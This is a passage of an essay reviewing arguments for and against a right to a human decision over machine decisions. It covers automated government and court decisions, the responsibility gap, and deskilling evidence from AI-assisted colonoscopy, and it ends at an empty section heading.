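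Huq argues against basing a right to a human decision on accuracy, because machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. He adds that American constitutional law promises nobody a correct decision, only a process that keeps mistakes acceptably rare across all cases. Insisting on human decisions can also leave people worse off, as it did in Flint, Michigan. A program there had proved very good at finding defective water pipes, but in 2018 the city gave in to pressure from residents and went back to having people decide where to look, and they found far fewer.

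A more promising argument is that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them. Some value this whether or not it changes the result. Huq doubts that taking part requires a human decider. A woman claiming welfare may have to lay out her failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes her, and a machine would spare her that. He suspects that the wish for a person is little more than an "aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share. But he admits in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan, who ties the law's moral claim on citizens to their taking part in it as equals. Allan's principle would still apply however much machines improved, and Huq says only that he doesn't find it compelling.

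People also want to take part because they know things that could change the result. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor. She lost federal housing assistance as a result, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq objects to the seemingly obvious remedy of letting everyone in her position reach such an official, because people whom the machine *rightly* refused will appeal too. He calls them Elizabeth Taylors, and thinks that who appeals will depend more on money and education than on merit.

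Some invented figures show how this could go wrong. A machine refuses housing to 1,000 applicants, 50 of them mistakenly. Of those refused, 200 appeal, including 30 of the 50 who were refused by mistake. If the official who hears the appeals is right 80% of the time, she corrects 24 of the mistaken refusals but also grants housing to 34 people who don't qualify. The total number of mistakes therefore rises from 50 to 60. Huq calls a safeguard that does more harm than good "undue process", borrowing the phrase from another scholar. He cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. He also notes that American judges' sentences diverged more after 2005, when the Supreme Court stopped treating the federal sentencing guidelines as binding.

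The two kinds of mistake need not count equally, and a council might accept giving out 34 undeserved flats to rescue 24 families. But Huq's argument about appeals is entirely about accuracy, so it has little force if the official hearing the appeal is as reliable as the machine. Taylor's case supports a right to be heard and to have mistakes corrected, but it doesn't establish that she needed a human. A machine that took her objection and checked the record again would have given her what she needed.

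The third ground Huq considers is that the state owes people decisions that are reasoned and individual. He answers the demand for individual treatment mainly by pointing out that people generalise too when they judge. Officials often give no reasons, as when the United States Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. Huq says a machine's reasons are already built into it, because its designers had purposes when they chose what it should predict and what data it should use. This is his least convincing reply, because the designers can explain why the program counts missed court dates, but they never considered the case of the particular man kept in jail by its decision.

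The last argument for a right to a human decision is that machine decisions could cause harm beyond the individual case. A government that no longer needs a person to approve each drone strike might order more of them. Power could shift further towards the state and the companies that hold the data. The law might also stop adapting, because a machine's designers have to specify its goals in advance. Huq takes these dangers seriously but thinks an individual right is a poor defence against them, since it works only when somebody invokes it. Audits and direct limits on concentrated power would protect everyone. A right can still contribute to such protection, as the right to sue does, but Huq is probably correct that these harms can't be its main justification.

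He concludes that people might do better with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed data and must meet the industry's usual standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality. He offers the idea tentatively and leaves most of the details for later. Taylor could use such a right to challenge the whole background-check system, but not to demand that a person reconsider her application.

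Huq also makes an exception, which people who cite him often overlook, for decisions with an ethical component. He says machines are unsuitable for these, at least until it becomes possible to "settle morals by machine". That would rule out machine decisions in all four of Vos's examples, from removing a child to sentencing an offender who pleads emotional distress. But the exception is about what machines can do, so it doesn't apply if we assume they decide as well as people.

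### A right to a better decision

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, restates Huq's conclusion in *A Right to a Better Decision*, a 2024 essay in The Regulatory Review. He argues that people should insist on the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. If a machine does better in the ways that matter, that is at least an initial reason against any right to a worse decision. He thinks people may one day demand a right to *machine* decisions, especially where human officials give their cases little attention or keep them waiting for years.

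Coglianese points out that people often like having no human involved. He says eBay customers who have used its automated dispute system are more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute. That may be partly because frequent traders have more disputes. How people feel about automation in a dispute over a second-hand camera is also weak evidence of how they would feel about it if they lost custody of a child.

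When the two decisions are equally good, Coglianese's right to the better one doesn't favour either, and the machine will usually be preferred because it costs less. Defenders of a human decision would reply that the decisions aren't equally good, because a decision's quality depends partly on who makes it. Coglianese's formula can't resolve that disagreement. If "better" covers only accuracy, speed and consistency, he has assumed that it doesn't matter who decides. If it also covers respect, he has to work out what respect requires.

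### Bearing the weight

Christine Susienka tries to say what it requires. Her argument has three premises:

- Everyone deserves recognition respect, simply as a person.
- When a judge or doctor makes a decision that could transform someone's life, this respect requires a person to bear its moral weight. That means endorsing it as right for this individual and facing what it will do to him.
- A machine can't bear that weight, because it can't take moral responsibility and doesn't share human vulnerability.

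She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases, and leaves the public to work out which ones. (She mistakenly lists Huq among the advocates of such a right.) Her complaint applies even when the machine was right and human experts would have decided the same. This distinguishes it from the usual worry about a responsibility gap, where a machine has caused harm and no person can fairly be blamed.

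The second premise is the easiest to attack. A man beginning a life sentence certainly deserves to have somebody recognise what is happening to him, but that person need not be whoever chose the sentence. It could be his lawyer, a prison chaplain, or an official who sat down with him and explained the machine's decision. Susienka's best reply is that these people have done nothing to him. A chaplain can be sorry for him but can't take responsibility for the sentence, whereas a judge who passes it is responsible for sending him to prison, and a decent judge will feel that. This is a reasonable account of what many people want from a judge, but it is less clear that the man has a *right* to it, since he may never learn what she felt.

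Real officials often fall well short of this picture. An official who decides 40 benefit claims in a seven-hour day has ten and a half minutes for each. If she fills in the same form every time and can't name one of the claimants that evening, she has borne no weight by Susienka's standard. Susienka could reply that the official has wronged the claimants by failing in a duty, and that they can demand more time and attention from her, whereas it makes no sense to accuse a machine of failing to care. That is true, but a claimant who has waited eight months gains very little from being ignored by someone who could have paid attention.

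Susienka's premises therefore support a right to a person who has the time to understand the case and the power to decide it differently. This right would cost more to provide than the one people usually ask for. A government that provides only a tired official has not met it, and if an equally accurate machine replaced her, her claimants would lose little. Huq and Susienka disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Huq wrote about decisions made in bulk and Susienka about a few grave ones.

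### Answering for a ruling

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas considers only the work of appeal judges and the rule of law in a narrow sense, under which laws must be public, clear and stable, and officials must follow them. This focus favours machines, which don't get tired or take bribes, but he argues that even here they can't supply everything of value. His argument doesn't rely on what a judge feels.

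Tasioulas thinks the main purpose of the rule of law is to respect people's ability to weigh reasons and act on them. Citizens can plan their lives around the law only if officials apply it. He adds that full respect also depends on *how* officials reach their decisions. He illustrates this with two doctors from Plato's *Laws*. The slave doctor treats patients by trial and error and explains nothing, while the free doctor discusses the illness with the patient and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Tasioulas thinks a machine trained on past cases resembles the slave doctor, even when it prescribes the right treatment.

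In his account, a machine's ruling lacks three things. The first is a proper explanation, which has to give the legal reasons that actually produced the ruling. (Afrouzi's demand for a genuine rationale is very similar, and open to the same doubts.) The second is answerability. A human judge has committed herself to the law and to her ruling when she could have done otherwise, so the losing side can hold her to that commitment. A machine's designers are answerable only for the system in general, not to this litigant for this result. The third is reciprocity. In a trial, citizen and judge both use their reason to work out what the same law requires of them, and each recognises that the other is doing so.

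Tasioulas mentions the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more errors. Dhami disagrees with them, but Tasioulas thinks they are right to see a form of respect in having their conduct judged by somebody who must answer for the judgement.

His argument depends mostly on the premise that the process matters in itself, and one of his examples for it is weak. He observes that we have reason to choose our own life partner even if a parent or a government analyst would choose better. But that choice is valuable because we make it ourselves, and a defendant doesn't choose his own sentence whether a judge or a machine passes it. The better evidence he gives is that people want their day in court even when they expect to lose, and value a judge's taking responsibility for a ruling they think is wrong.

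Justice Kristina Stern, in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, draws on her experience as an appeal judge in New South Wales to point out that the public accepts jury verdicts even though juries give no reasons and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. She suggests that when machines decide, people may therefore be troubled by the absence of a human and moral framework rather than the absence of an explanation. Jurors don't answer to the defendant either, since they leave after the verdict and in many countries may not discuss the case. Of Tasioulas's three values, only reciprocity fits the jury well, and he describes juries as a way of widening it.

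Stern also doubts that the comparison has the same result everywhere. Where a government pressures its judges, their stated reasons may not be the real ones, and a machine might look more attractive. But she adds that the same government could pressure whoever builds the machine.

Tasioulas anticipates the objection that he compares real machines with ideal judges. He replies that human judging has value because it makes explanation, answerability and reciprocity at least possible, which gives people something to hope for. As with the tired official, that hope is worth more where somebody is trying to fulfil it. He also grants that speed or consistency may outweigh these three values in a particular kind of case, and that the choice has to be made piece by piece. His argument gives courts a reason to keep human judges, but it doesn't show that people have an absolute right to one.

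### Judges who could be judged

Another defence of human judgement centres on the jury. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2018), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expected machines to outperform people eventually and looked for an argument that would still hold when they did. They argue that citizens of a democracy govern themselves as equals, so those who judge should also be liable to be judged. A juror who convicts a man of theft knows that they could one day be on trial too. A machine will never be on trial for theft, so when it convicts someone, citizens are no longer judging one another.

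One objection is that the roles are often not reversible in practice. A judge deciding an asylum claim was usually born a citizen of the country and will never have to seek refuge in it. A wealthy judge of sixty is very unlikely to face eviction. A defender of the argument can answer that equality before the law depends on status rather than probability. The judge is subject to the same law of theft as the defendant, however unlikely she is to steal. This answer works for crimes that anyone could commit, but it doesn't help the asylum seeker, who is subject to a law that can't apply to his judge.

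A stronger objection is that citizens could put themselves under the machine. If a parliament adopts a sentencing program that applies equally to its own members, everyone who chose it is exposed to it. This is a kind of self-government, and we already accept it with speed cameras. The best reply is that legislators accept a general risk without considering anyone in particular, while a juror has to consider what she would think fair in one defendant's place. If imagining this matters only because it makes jurors more careful, the reply is about performance, and an equally good machine would answer it. The reply is an objection of principle to the machine only if citizens owe each other that act of imagination whatever its effect on the verdict, which is more plausible for a murder trial than for a parking fine.

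### When nobody knows what "better" means

Courtney Cox argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026) that both sides have overlooked a common difficulty. A judge may know all the facts of a case and still be unsure what she ought to do, because she is unsure which principle is right. Philosophers call this normative uncertainty.

Cox invents a case. An empty self-driving car is careering towards a crossing where a van full of law students has broken down. Turner, a security researcher, hacks into the car and saves them, but she can steer it only to the right, where it hits a cyclist called Primo. He sues her. On one theory of the law, Turner must pay, because nobody may use a person's body merely as a means of saving others. On a rival theory, she acted out of public necessity, which is a complete defence. The judge finds the two theories equally convincing, and each implies that the other's answer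 is obviously wrong. Since he has no reason to prefer either ruling, Cox says he can rationally toss a coin. He then has to decide whether to say so in his opinion:

| Ruling | If the first theory is right | If the second theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Primo wins | Right | Obviously wrong |
| Turner wins | Obviously wrong | Right |
| Turner wins, and the judge admits tossing a coin | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

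The last ruling is wrong on either theory, because both hold that the case has a clear answer. A conscientious judge will therefore leave the coin out of his ruling and give the second theory's reasons, even though they didn't decide the matter for him. Critics of machine judges demand an explanation that matches the real basis of the decision. Cox concludes that even an ideal human judge wouldn't give one in a case like this, so the demand doesn't favour human judges over machines.

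Judges can be more candid than this suggests. They admit in many opinions that the arguments are finely balanced, and Cox accepts that they sometimes reveal their doubts, though she thinks doing so has drawbacks for them. Exact ties are rare, but she argues that the mismatch also appears in lopsided cases, whenever a judge weighs what would happen if her preferred theory were wrong. The argument weakens Tasioulas's first value the most. It doesn't undermine his second, because the judge in Primo's case still has to answer for his ruling, however he reached it.

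Cox also thinks Huq and Coglianese assume that we know what a better decision is. Designers usually have to fix a machine's objective in advance, and when they are unsure which objective is right, they tend to pick the likeliest one, which can be irrational. Suppose they are 60% confident in one sentencing principle and 40% in another, but following the first if it is wrong would do an injustice ten times as bad as following the second if it is wrong. If the lesser injustice counts as 1, the first principle carries an expected injustice of 4 (40% of 10) and the second 0.6 (60% of 1). Designers who picked the likelier principle would be taking the worse risk, and the machine would repeat their choice in every case.

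This criticism applies to machines with a fixed objective, and Cox notes that engineers are already working on ones that remain uncertain about their goals. A language model's answer can also set out both theories and state that it can't choose between them. Cox thinks the deeper question is how many cases we should settle at once. Designers of self-driving cars have to choose a rule beforehand because there is no time for debate during a crash. Courts may exist partly to confront hard cases one at a time, which is a reason to keep people deciding them even if nobody can show that people decide better.

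Cox's argument also limits when we can assume the machine is as good as the judge. We can check many decisions later, as when a biopsy shows whether a diagnosis was right or an arrest shows that a prediction was wrong. We have no comparable test for whether a court was right to let Turner off, so saying that the machine does as well there means only that it agrees with people whose own answers are in doubt.

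### What a human decision costs

Where we can check the answers, the machine is sometimes much better than the person, and insisting on a human decision then means accepting more mistakes. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

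If those results carried over to real patients, leaving the diagnosis to a generalist instead of the machine would mean 47 fewer correct diagnoses in every 100 very hard cases and 33 fewer in every 100 emergency cases. The first figure probably overstates the loss, because a hospital would send many of the very hard cases to specialists. The emergency figure is a better guide to ordinary practice, though a doctor at the bedside can see things that a simulation leaves out, and she often corrects a wrong first diagnosis before it does harm. Even if only half the gap remained in a real emergency department, about one patient in six would get a wrong diagnosis that the machine would have avoided.

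How much accuracy is lost depends on how often the person departs from the machine. Suppose a doctor sees MAI-DxO's answer in each emergency case and replaces it with her own one time in ten. If she chose those cases at random, the pair would be right 76.7% of the time, and her involvement would lose about three correct diagnoses in 100, compared with 33 if she decided every case herself. She might choose well and improve on the machine, or choose badly and do worse. If she always accepted the machine's answer, her involvement would take up her time without reducing accuracy, but the decision would hardly be hers.

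Medicine has a good way round this dilemma. A diagnosis is a finding of fact, and the decisions that follow, such as whether to try a harsh treatment, belong largely to the patient. A machine can find the disease while a doctor explains it, recommends a treatment and takes responsibility for that recommendation, which would satisfy most of what Susienka asks of doctors. Courts can't divide the work as easily. A machine could establish how fast a car was going, but Susienka and Tasioulas want a person to decide whether the driver deserves prison.

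Human decisions also take time, which is a disadvantage even when the machine is no more accurate. Tasioulas cites a 2019 book by Richard Susskind that put the court backlog at 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. These figures are old, and they don't show how many of the cases a machine could properly decide. Still, they make it hard to defend human judging by describing an attentive judge, since many of the people waiting have no judge yet.

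If a tribunal receives 12,000 claims a year and its judges can decide only 10,000, then after five years 10,000 people will be waiting, and a new claimant will wait a year. The queue would stop growing if one claimant in six accepted a machine's decision. A claimant who insists on a judge instead of accepting the machine's decision therefore lengthens the wait for everyone behind them in the queue.

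### Who should pay, and who may decline?

A government can also shorten the queue by appointing more judges at taxpayers' expense. If the state owes a person a human decision as a matter of respect, the state should pay for it, as it pays for juries and for the defence of people who can't afford a lawyer. It would be unfair to make the next claimant wait longer instead, because that claimant doesn't owe anyone a human decision. If the wish for a person is only a preference, as Huq suspects, it seems fair to let those who have it wait longer or pay a fee. But with a fee, poorer people would have to accept the machine's decision while the well-off could choose a human one.

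The more the risk of a human decision falls on people who didn't ask for it, the stronger the reason for it has to be. A patient who prefers a doctor's diagnosis to a more accurate machine's takes the risk mostly on herself, which is a strong reason to respect her choice. A defendant who insists on a bail decision from a judge who is less accurate than the machine puts other people at risk, because he may harm someone if the judge wrongly releases him.

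A person can give up most rights that exist for her own sake. Susienka accepts this and says we shouldn't prevent people from having AI judges if they want them. Her example is someone whose country's courts have treated people like him unfairly for generations. The other arguments make waiver harder to justify. If Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are right, human judgement is part of how citizens govern themselves, so one defendant can't give it up on everyone's behalf. But many American defendants already give up a jury trial, and most plead guilty without any trial, so the law doesn't require defendants to accept even a jury.

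Consent also has to be free. A tenant hasn't freely chosen a machine's ruling today if the alternative is to wait two years for a judge while her landlord keeps the deposit. A court that offered the choice would have to keep the wait for a judge tolerable, which would bring back much of the expense the machine was supposed to save. And if the tenant wants the machine but the landlord wants a judge, the court needs a reason to prefer one party's choice over the other's.

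Letting people choose would also change the results, even if judge and machine were equally accurate overall, because they make different mistakes. In Posner and Saran's war crimes case, sympathy for the general swayed many of the judges but not GPT-4o. Defendants would do better to choose a human if they were likeable but had a bad case, and the machine if they had a good legal argument but an unpleasant manner. If they chose well, the courts would be more lenient than with either kind of judge alone, without any legislature having voted for that.

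## What happens to people who hand their decisions over?

Susienka wants a judge to bear the weight of a sentence for the sake of the person being sentenced. Handing the decision to a machine also affects the judge, who escapes the blame and distress but loses practice at judging. Doctors, officials and citizens who hand over decisions can gain and lose in the same ways.

### When nobody is to blame

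Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that we can fairly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer controls the design, and the user gains control by learning from the operating manual what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this division, because neither maker nor user can predict what it will do in a particular case.

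One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, for use where there is no experienced pathologist. Suppose such a program keeps learning from new images at a rural clinic, and one day it reports cancer in a healthy farmer. A surgeon removes part of his lung. When the mistake comes to light, he looks for someone to blame:

- The programmers who built it made it raise false alarms rather than miss cancers, which was a sensible choice, and they told buyers so. They had no control over what it learned later.
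- The health authority that bought it had good evidence that it saved lives, and couldn't find a pathologist to employ instead.
- The technician who ran it prepared the farmer's sample exactly as the manual instructed.
- The surgeon who relied on it couldn't read the images herself, and delay would have been dangerous if the farmer had really had cancer.

All four acted reasonably, and it makes no sense to blame the program. A pathologist who made the same mistake through carelessness would have deserved blame. Matthias considers having an expert confirm each diagnosis, but points out that a clinic with an expert wouldn't need the program.

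The gap is narrower than this makes it look. Careful pathologists misread samples too, and nobody deserves blame then either. The people who built and bought the program couldn't predict the farmer's diagnosis, but they could measure how often healthy people got false alarms and decide whether that rate was acceptable. If the rate rose as the program learned and nobody was checking, the health authority was at fault. A gap remains when everyone has checked properly and the program still makes a mistake that would have been negligent in a person.

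Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that armies should not use weapons that choose their own targets, because fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. If such a weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime, he thought somebody ought to stand trial. He considered the designers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself, and rejected all three. The designers had built it to act independently, the officer couldn't control what it chose, and punishing a machine is pointless.

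### What liability leaves out

One reply is to decide beforehand who will answer for a machine's mistakes. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command can do this. Civil law does something similar through strict liability, which makes a company pay for certain kinds of harm even if it wasn't careless. A legislature could require the health authority to compensate every patient in the farmer's position, and the authority could insure itself. Matthias himself notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault.

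How much liability achieves depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, lists five gaps, taken from a European Commission report on driverless vehicles. After a crash, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame and nobody to pay. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it, and nobody who tries to become the sort of person who takes responsibility for what machines do. Liability provides the payment and gives whoever would have to pay a reason to prevent the harm, but it can't make anyone deserve blame. The farmer would receive money from people who had done nothing wrong and had no reason to feel remorse. For similar reasons, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) object to treating the gap as a single problem that new legal or technical tools could solve.

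The philosopher Daniel Tigard thinks that if nobody deserves blame, the wish to blame somebody is misplaced. That seems right about the farmer, whose surgeon did her best. His view is less comforting when an organisation chose the machine so that nobody would take the blame. Danaher discusses this danger, which other philosophers call agency laundering. Their example is Facebook, which denied responsibility for antisemitic advertising that its algorithm had helped to target. Facebook cited the system's complexity, although it controlled the system and profited from the advertising. Liability helps, because an organisation that will have to pay anyway gains less by blaming a machine.

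### Tragic choices

Danaher himself argues that we should sometimes welcome a gap when we face tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and fulfilling one doesn't cancel the other. His standard case is a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it.

He borrows an explanation from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If you believe you married on a Friday and then discover it was a Saturday, you drop the first belief entirely. But if you want both a holiday in Aruba and a summer in New York, and choose Aruba, you may still want New York. Williams thought conflicting obligations were like conflicting desires, so the doctor who saves one patient still feels that she failed the other.

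Some philosophers reply that she had only one real duty, perhaps to the patient likely to gain more years of healthy life, and has nothing to regret if she fulfilled it. Danaher answers that the choice will still *seem* tragic to her, so the distress is real whichever theory is correct. This shows that such choices hurt the people who make them, but not that blaming them is unfair. If there was a right answer, a doctor who carelessly missed it may deserve some blame.

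Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. In illusionism, people persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic. In delegation, they pass it to somebody or something else. In responsibilisation, they make the choice themselves and live with it. He doesn't apply these to ending life support, one of Vos's four examples, but that decision is a good test of all three. Suppose a woman has been unconscious for five weeks. Her doctor gives her a one in 20 chance of waking, probably with severe disabilities. She left no instructions, so the doctor asks her daughter what her mother would have wanted.

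The daughter could tell herself that there was never any hope. This might get her through the funeral, and it would be cruel to correct her there. But there was one chance in 20, and if she and the doctor convince themselves there is no hope *before* they decide, neither will ask what her mother would have thought of those odds.

The daughter could also ask the doctor to decide. That would relieve her, but an intensive care doctor who does this for every family may end up with too great a burden. Danaher compares such doctors to the people who review violent and abusive posts for Facebook, who suffer from seeing the posts so that other users don't have to. He thinks a machine's great advantage is that it could make the decision without suffering. The daughter and the hospital benefit fully only if everyone accepts that neither is responsible for the machine's decision, which means accepting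 the responsibility gap.

Delegation is more suitable for allocating the ventilator than for the daughter's decision about her mother's treatment. When two strangers have equal claims to one machine, even drawing lots is defensible. But whether to end the mother's treatment depends largely on what she would have wanted, and her daughter probably knows more about that than anyone. If the machine doesn't consult the daughter, it may decide wrongly. If it does, she has helped to decide and again bears part of the burden. She may also feel that she deserted her mother by leaving the decision to a program. On Williams's account, an obligation she didn't fulfil would still trouble her.

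In the third approach, the doctor might say that she recommends stopping and will take responsibility for the recommendation. The daughter would then have a say without being solely responsible for the decision. Susienka would add that recognition respect requires someone to take responsibility for it. Angry relatives may blame the doctor whatever she recommends. Danaher is right that people blame too readily when every option was bad, and he hopes machines will break the habit. Hospitals could also try to protect doctors from unfair blame and support them better, while keeping them involved in the decision.

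The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget, he thinks they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field. They are responsible for going to the arbitrator, but not for where he draws the line. This is a good answer to Di Nucci, but the arbitrator is still responsible for the line, so the example only shows that responsibility can move from one person to another. Danaher needs more than that, because a machine can't take over responsibility.

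He sensibly argues that people should delegate only choices that really are tragic, after open discussion and to a system they have reason to trust, and that a public insurance fund could compensate anyone harmed. He also thinks it may sometimes be better if nobody can see how the system weighs one value against another, because seeing the trade-off brings the burden back. But he wants people to be confident that the system takes moral trade-offs seriously, and that is hard to establish if it is designed to hide them.

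### Is judgement a skill?

Danaher also accepts that people who delegate too readily may let their moral "muscles" waste away, a worry he takes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. The underlying idea goes back to Aristotle, who wrote that people become just by acting justly, as builders learn by building. On this view, a judge gets better at noticing what matters in a case by deciding many cases and seeing what comes of them, and she gets worse if she stops. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, writing in MIT Sloan Management Review, add that judgement draws on imagination, reflection and empathy as well as reasoning. They fear that people who rely on calculation instead will come to think of the right answer as merely the correct output.

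The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor's success at finding growths in the bowel is easier to measure than moral skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics switched the system on or off according to the date, so doctors worked with it on only some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

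Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The drop has several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take patients off their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The rate fell furthest at the clinics where it had been highest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good few months. The number of *advanced* adenomas found per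 colonoscopy hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, advises caution about concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Three of the researchers later wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

A Norwegian trial is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, for Poland, or any polyp of at least five millimetres, for Norway, so the two countries' figures are not directly comparable.

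| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after giving up AI than before using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, they still had their skill but had got used to help and looked less hard on days without it.

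The Norwegian result doesn't rule out deskilling. AI made no significant difference to what the experienced doctors found, so they may have paid it little attention and relied on it little. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout the trial, which took most of them about two years, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Two of them did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase.

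Other evidence is thin and mostly favourable to AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, cites as reassuring a three-year study in which doctors' detection rates without AI held up. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but it compared only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

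### From polyps to moral judgement

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. If that is the cause, a judge who expects a program to point out anything unusual in a file may similarly read less closely, and then miss the sick child mentioned on page 40 when the program is off. The comparison with endoscopy is most convincing here, because noticing such facts depends partly on attention.

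It is less convincing for the weighing that comes afterwards. An endoscopist looks for adenomas only at work, but a judge who stops passing sentence still has to decide whether to forgive a friend or report a colleague. Such decisions may keep much of her moral judgement in use, though probably not her sense of how long a burglar should spend in prison. A loss would also be harder to detect, because no laboratory test can show that a sentence was just. Researchers could have judges use a sentencing program on some days but not others, and check whether they began to overlook relevant facts on the days without it. None of these studies did anything like that, so the fear that moral judgement will decline is reasonable but not yet confirmed.

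### Citizens and the law

Susienka also worries about citizens who never judge anyone in court. She relies on a 1937 essay on running schools by the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy required every adult to help form the values that people live by together, for the general good and for each person's own development. People who feel shut out lose what he called "effective responsibility", the sense that what happens in their society is partly up to them. Susienka fears the same result if AI works out people's preferences from their data and acts for them. People who never have to argue for a policy, or listen to anyone else's argument, may stop thinking of it as theirs.

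The argument is strong against a machine that replaces voting or public debate, and fairly strong against one that replaces juries. It is weaker against one that replaces a judge, because most citizens already have no part in a judge's decisions. A country that openly debated the rules for a sentencing program might involve its citizens more than one that left sentencing to professionals. Keeping them involved would be harder ten years later, when the program was routine.

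Susienka takes a more specific reason for keeping people in court from the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society, anyone who says what the law requires also raises the question of whether to obey it. Susienka adds that people who have to apply a law to someone in front of them keep asking whether the law is right. Her examples of refusal include people who defied the Fugitive Slave Act, which required Americans to help return those who had escaped from slavery, and jurors who think a law is unjust and so acquit a defendant they know is guilty. When death was the automatic sentence for murder, American juries' refusals to convict helped persuade legislatures to change the law, a warning legislators would not have had from a machine that convicted everyone the evidence proved guilty.

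Refusal isn't always admirable. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the two men who had murdered Emmett Till, a black boy of 14. Reliable machines would prevent such acquittals, but they would also remove people's power to resist a cruel law. A machine could report every case in which the law seemed to give an unjust result, perhaps more consistently than judges do, but somebody would have to read the reports and care enough to act on them. People also don't always resist the harsh laws they apply, as Sandra Lockett's death sentence showed.

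### More time for the hard cases

People who hand over routine decisions may judge the remaining ones better. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. A doctor who doesn't have to scan every frame for growths can spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and working out which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI to calculators and autopilots, and think the change is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the system is off or wrong.

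The possible gain is large. If a machine took over the 30 simplest of an official's 40 daily benefit claims, she could spend 42 minutes on each of the rest instead of ten and a half, enough to telephone a claimant and ask about something odd on the form. This would bring her much closer to the attentive decision-maker Susienka describes, but only if her managers let her keep the time. If they gave her 40 difficult claims a day instead, she would still have ten and a half minutes for each, with no easy ones in between.

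Officials also learn from routine cases. An official recognises an unusual claim partly because she has seen hundreds of ordinary ones, but her successor may never see an ordinary claim. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks on how well people perform with and without it. A benefits office could do the same by giving its officials a random sample of simple claims to decide unaided. If the machine is more accurate, the claimants in that sample will get slightly worse decisions so that the officials stay competent. The office could reduce that harm by having the machine check the officials' answers before they take effect, or by using old claims, though officials may take less care when their answers don't affect anyone's benefits.

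## What do people refuse to hand over, and does their refusal settle anything?

Much of the public doesn't want certain work handed over to AI at all. For *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, from file clerk to priest. They wanted to separate objections to how well AI performs from objections on principle.

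### Better, cheaper and still unwelcome

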